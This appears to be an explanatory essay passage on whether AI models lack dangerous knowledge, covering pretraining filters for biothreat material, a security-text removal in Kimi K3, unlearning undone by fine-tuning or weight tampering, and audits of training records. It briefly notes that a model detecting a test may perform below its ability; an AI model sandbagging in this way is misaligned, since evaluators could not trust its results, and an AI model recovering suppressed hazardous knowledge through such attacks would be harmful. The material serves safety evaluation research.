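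The test also supplies much of the specialised knowledge that a model might lack. It provides the source code and a hint, so the model needs no prior knowledge of the flaw. The removal might have had a larger effect on a test that required the model to find both the target and the weakness without help.

Another possible explanation is that K3 already had much of the knowledge. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 with much more computing used in the later stages of training. Removing material from those stages could not erase what K3 had learned in its original *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. K3 may have known a good deal about security without being able to carry out a long task, so its low score does not rule this out. To distinguish between the two explanations, Moonshot would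 have to train a model from scratch without the security text, which would be very expensive at this size.

### Filtering biology from pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did train models from scratch in *Deep Ignorance*, though much smaller ones. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learned from 550 billion tokens of text. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included more science and more examples of following instructions. The researchers wanted the models to lack facts related to biological threats, and used published material as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

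The filter worked in three steps:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the targeted subjects. The researchers kept 6,178 terms that were characteristic of those papers and less common in general biology.
2. The filter kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90 percent of them.
3. A strict version removed all the others. A milder version passed them to a *classifier*, a small model trained to recognise the targeted knowledge, and removed only those that it flagged.

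The strict version removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the first stage and 9.4 percent in the last. Using the classifier in the last stage reduced the share removed there to 5 percent. Even when the classifier was used in both stages, filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

Measuring what the models knew was difficult. On the original four-option questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, while guessing would score 25 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model never sees the options together and the researchers check which answer the model gives the highest probability. Guessing would score 25 percent in this format too.

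| Training text | Targeted biology, options shown | Targeted biology, options hidden | General knowledge, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict filter, then classifier in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and their general knowledge barely changed. With the options shown, they scored 9 or 10 points above guessing. Some of that margin may come from knowledge the filter missed, and some from ruling out implausible answers. The unfiltered model had not learned much of the material either, since it beat guessing by only 11 points with the options hidden. An unfiltered frontier model would have learned far more, and the experiment cannot show whether filtering would work as completely at that level.

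O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about the targeted subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

That is still a limited amount of training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands, and that a few thousand more would cost little. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain, because the papers and questions they used cost their creators more than $200,000. OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss left this route largely untested.

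### Why facts may be easier to keep out than skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge because only a small share of the training documents contain it. If a developer removes every page that gives the melting point of an obscure compound, a model has little else to learn the number from. The exploit test is closer to a test of multiplication. If the developer removes every page containing 37 × 48, the model can still work out the answer because it learned to multiply from other examples.

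Facts are also easier for a filter to find than skills. A paper about a particular virus will usually name it, so a list of terms can catch the paper. But a lesson in debugging may help a future hacker without mentioning security.

Filtering has worked less well at removing harmful tendencies than at removing precise knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data, and their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to attempt a forbidden request.

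However, the contrast between Kimi and *Deep Ignorance* is only suggestive. K3 is about 400 times as large as the models in the biology experiment, Moonshot filtered later stages of training, and the test of K3 provided information that the biology questions did not. A fairer comparison would remove hacking material and biological material from the pretraining of otherwise identical models. The line between facts and skills may also shift as models improve, because a strong enough model might infer some missing facts from those it learned.

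### Knowledge that is gone and knowledge that is suppressed

Developers often discover a problem after they have trained a model, when filtering the training data would mean retraining the model from scratch. *Unlearning*, which takes less compute, is further training meant to remove particular knowledge and leave the rest intact. If the model's score then falls, the knowledge may be gone, or the model may still have it but have stopped using it.

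Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight unlearning methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the model answered 70 percent of the hazardous biology questions correctly. Afterwards, the best version from each method scored between 24 and 32 percent, close to guessing. Prompts designed to recover the knowledge raised none of them above 39 percent, so evaluators who could only send prompts might have concluded that most of it was gone.

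But when the researchers altered the models' internal activity or weights, seven of the eight models scored at least 57 percent. The eighth reached only 36 percent, but it had trouble producing fluent text, so its low score may reflect general damage. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning can undo leading unlearning methods. Unlearning had suppressed most of the knowledge without removing it.

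A low score after unlearning therefore needs further evidence. The most useful comparison is with a model of the same design that never saw the material:

| Test | If the knowledge is suppressed | If the knowledge is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model on unrelated text | Its score on the removed facts may recover | Its score stays low |
| Teach it half of the removed facts | The other half may return as well | The other half improves no more than in the comparison model |
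| Teach it all of the removed facts | It learns them faster than the comparison model | It learns them at about the same speed |

O'Brien and colleagues ran a version of the first test by fine-tuning their models on Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit-breaking, a method that disrupts the internal activity behind unwanted answers, but did not raise the filtered models' scores. The Wikipedia text is very unlikely to have taught the models the dangerous facts, so the circuit-broken models' recovery is good evidence that circuit-breaking had not removed them.

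The comparison model matters because a model's score can rise even when it has recovered no knowledge. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, and the models' scores on the real questions often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

Several researchers have argued that a model lacks a capability if it resists many kinds of tampering. Resistance to tampering is better evidence than resistance to prompts, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound and that other attacks might do better. A record of the training data gives evaluators a reason, independent of how many attacks they tried, to believe the capability is absent.

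### Missing facts supplied by the user

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when somebody provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Adding circuit-breaking made them worse at using it, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage that contained the answer.

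An agent with a search tool can look for such passages. The researchers reply that a person with the same tool could find them without the model's help, so the model might add little. This reply is reasonable if the answer is in one easily found paper, but weaker if the user needs help choosing among hundreds of papers or combining them. A training record is direct evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, but not that a person using the model with a search engine cannot get it.

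### What a filter misses

The keyword list caught about 98 percent of the labelled test documents that contained the targeted knowledge. The remaining 2 percent can matter when the same fact appears in many documents. If the filter has a 98 percent chance of catching each document, a fact that appears in 100 documents would survive in two of them on average. That may be too few for a model to learn the fact, but a well-known fact that appears in 10,000 documents would survive in about 200.

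The documents that a real filter misses are unlikely to be independent of one another. A filter based on a list of English terms will miss most documents in other languages and can't detect dangerous content in diagrams. The biology experiment avoided these two problems by using English web text and models that did not process images, but developers of larger models would face both. Dangerous material can also enter the training data through another model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Whether or not the accusation is true, a developer that trains on generated text has to filter that text as well as human-written documents.

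A stricter filter also discards a good deal of harmless science. Only 44 to 58 percent of the test documents that the keyword list flagged contained the targeted knowledge.

### Whether outsiders can check the record

O'Brien and colleagues note that several frontier developers have said they filter harmful material from pretraining. None gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. Outsiders can learn what a developer intended from such a statement, but very little about the model.

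Moonshot published a comparison with and without the removal, which is more than most developers have done. Outsiders can test the released weights, as AISI did, but they do not have the version that scored 90.5 percent. The launch post also did not describe the training data, so outsiders cannot count the removed documents or look for any that were missed.

An auditor with access to the data could search it for a sample of dangerous facts, including rewordings and translations. The auditor would also need evidence that this data produced the model's weights, since a company could present a clean collection and train on another. The auditor could check this by repeating part of the training from a saved copy of the model and comparing the results. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, their filtering code and many intermediate copies, which makes this check more practical. But a $476,000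 computing contract covered all of their pretraining, and repeating even a small part of K3's would cost far more. Complete openness would also mean publishing everything the filter removed, which would give readers a convenient collection of hazardous documents.

### Adding a null result

A training record changes how likely a capability seems before testing, and a null result then lowers that probability further. In the earlier example, a null result from a test with a 60 percent detection rate lowered the chance of a capability from 30 to 15 percent. If a record the evaluators have checked has already lowered the chance to 5 percent, the same null result lowers it to 2 percent. If the evaluators think the record is only 80 percent likely to be accurate, and would return to 30 percent if it were inaccurate, the chance after the test is about 4 percent.

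The training record is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill when general abilities can supply that skill. If removing hacking material lowered the initial estimate of the probability that a model can hack only from 30 to 27 percent, a null test result would then lower it to 13 percent, compared with 15 percent if the material had not been removed.

The two kinds of evidence complement each other because they usually fail for different reasons. A model that detects a test may perform below its ability, but that does not change which documents it was trained on. If a filter misses a document, a good test can reveal that the model learned from it. The unfiltered model is also a ready-made positive control. If a test does not find the capability in that model either, the test cannot show that the filter worked.

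Evaluators can lose this advantage by building the filter and the test from the same material. *Deep Ignorance* took its filter's keywords from a collection of papers that includes the sources of the test questions, and used the same collection for its fine-tuning attacks. A dangerous subject missing from that collection could pass through the filter and never come up in the test. To find such a gap, evaluators need questions from specialists who have not seen the keyword list.
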